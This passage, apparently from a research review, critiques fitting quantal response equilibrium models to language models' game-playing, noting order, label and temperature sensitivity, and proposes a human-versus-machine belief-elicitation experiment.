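A single λ is useful only if it stays fairly stable when the same game is presented differently. In Foster's experiment, it often wasn't stable. When the models had to answer immediately, Gemma 4 chose the first action in the instructions 78 percent of the time. Nemotron 3.5 chose an action 48 percentage points more often when its label was Z than when it was W.

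Reasoning made the payoffs matter more, but it didn't remove these effects. In the version with equal prizes, Gemma 4 as Row chose whichever action was listed first in all 1,440 answers. Foster had listed each action first equally often, so the average was exactly 50 percent. Anyone who saw only that average would conclude that Gemma 4 was choosing at random, even though every choice could be predicted from the order of the actions.

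Users can also change a model's λ by changing its temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its answers. In a task about guessing which box a ball came from, *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) estimates a λ close to infinity at temperature 0, 13.25 at 0.5 and 8.93 at 1. A person who has only used a model at one temperature may therefore misjudge its precision at another.

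### Fitting truncated QRE to language models

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, fitted truncated QRE to 22 language models that each played 13 games 30 times. They used the version with Poisson-distributed levels, where λ = γk and the average level is τ. They interpreted τ as a language model's depth of reasoning and γ as the effect of the particular game, and ranked o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 highest.

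Estimates of τ for the same AI system vary a great deal across games and payoffs. In the competitive game, Granite 3.1 8B has a τ of 1.43 with the standard payoffs, 0.003 with payoffs about twice as large, and 3.43 with payoffs about a third as large. DeepSeek-R1's τ is 0.08 in the standard competitive game and 3.55 in a game about cooperation. If τ measured a general depth of reasoning, it shouldn't change this much, especially since γ is meant to absorb differences between games.

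Jia and colleagues estimated both parameters separately for each game, which is part of the problem. In a symmetric game with two actions, the data consist of a single frequency, which can't determine two parameters. Suppose a model cooperates in 6 of 30 rounds of their standard prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives a higher payoff. At least two very different pairs of values predict this 20 percent rate. If τ is 0.92 and γ is very large, 40 percent of the answers come from level 0, half of those answers are to cooperate, and all answers from higher levels are to defect. If τ is 3 and γ is about 0.4, players at every level sometimes cooperate.

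Their fits often seem to have produced the first kind of explanation. If only level 0 chooses the less common action, n such choices in 30 rounds give τ = −ln(2n/30). For 13, 12, 6, 4 and 3 such choices, τ is 0.143, 0.223, 0.916, 1.322 and 1.609, and all five values appear among the published estimates for two-action games. In those cases, τ only measures how often the model chose the less common action.

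The study also can't show whether language models misjudge people. Jia and colleagues didn't ask the models for their beliefs, and the instructions described the opponent only as another player. Truncated QRE assumes there is no overestimation, so a good fit would not be evidence against overestimation.

### An experiment to distinguish the models

A better test would have people and language models play the same games and state what they expect of each other. Suppose measurements had shown that a machine has λ = 20 and a person has λ = 1, and that people in Column's seat choose L 39 percent of the time. The models would then predict the following in the example game:

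| Model | L, as the machine expects it from a person | Machine chooses U | L, as a person expects it from a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated QRE, machine's limit above all people | 39% | 100% | undefined if all machines are above the person's limit |
| Self-centred beliefs | 20% | 53% | 39% |
| Noisy introspection, t = 4.1 | 3% | almost never | 50% |
| Weizsäcker's model | 20–50% | 50–100% | 20–50% |

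Unrestricted SQRE has no line in the table because it would allow almost any of these results.

The researchers would first measure each player's own precision without involving beliefs. They could tell Row that a program will choose L with a stated probability, such as 15, 25 or 35 percent. Row then makes the same calculation as in the game but doesn't have to predict anyone. For a language model, this task is more informative than a choice between two sure amounts, which it would probably always get right.

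Next, everyone would play against a person, a named version of a language model, or an opponent whose type the researchers don't disclose. The order should be random, because all of Barak and Costa-Gomes's students played against people first. If players' beliefs are self-centred, disclosing the opponent's type should make no difference. As in Friedman and Ward's experiment, players would state beliefs about choices that others had already made, and would earn more for accurate answers. Some players should not state beliefs, since asking can change how people play.

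The experiment needs several games to separate a player's own precision from the precision they attribute to others. Raising Column's payoff in the cell (U, R) from 1 to 2 would be a better way to measure attributed precision than doubling all of Column's payoffs, which would work poorly if players pay attention only to relative payoffs. The increase makes R more attractive relative to L, so a self-centred machine with λ = 20 would choose U 36 percent of the time instead of 53 percent. A machine that treats Column's choice as a coin flip would still choose U.

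The experiment should also include games that a model is unlikely to have memorised. Zhang and Sarkar designed one for five players in a ring, each of whom asks for an amount from 1 to 20. A player gets a bonus of 10 for asking for exactly 3 less than the neighbour on one side, and a bonus of 3 for asking for exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the other. Starting from 20, players at successive levels of reasoning ask for 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A model that subtracts 3 at every step would get the fourth wrong, giving 8 instead of 18.

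To test the effect of stakes, the researchers would multiply all payoffs by ten in some rounds and pay people accordingly. They would also vary the labels and order of the actions, as Foster did, and repeat some questions word for word. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) asks 100 of its 500 questions ten times each to estimate precision separately from occasional lapses. Unfinished answers need separate treatment, and *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) warns that reasoning models can use up their text allowance without any visible sign.

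The stated beliefs are essential because choices alone could mislead. A machine that expects people to choose L 20 percent of the time, but always picks the action with the big prize, makes the same choices as one that correctly expects 39 percent. The rounds against the program would help show whether the machine acts on its beliefs. When the program chooses L only 15 percent of the time, D is worth 0.85 and U is worth 0.60. A machine that still chooses U is choosing it for the big prize, so we can't infer what it expects of people from its choices against them.
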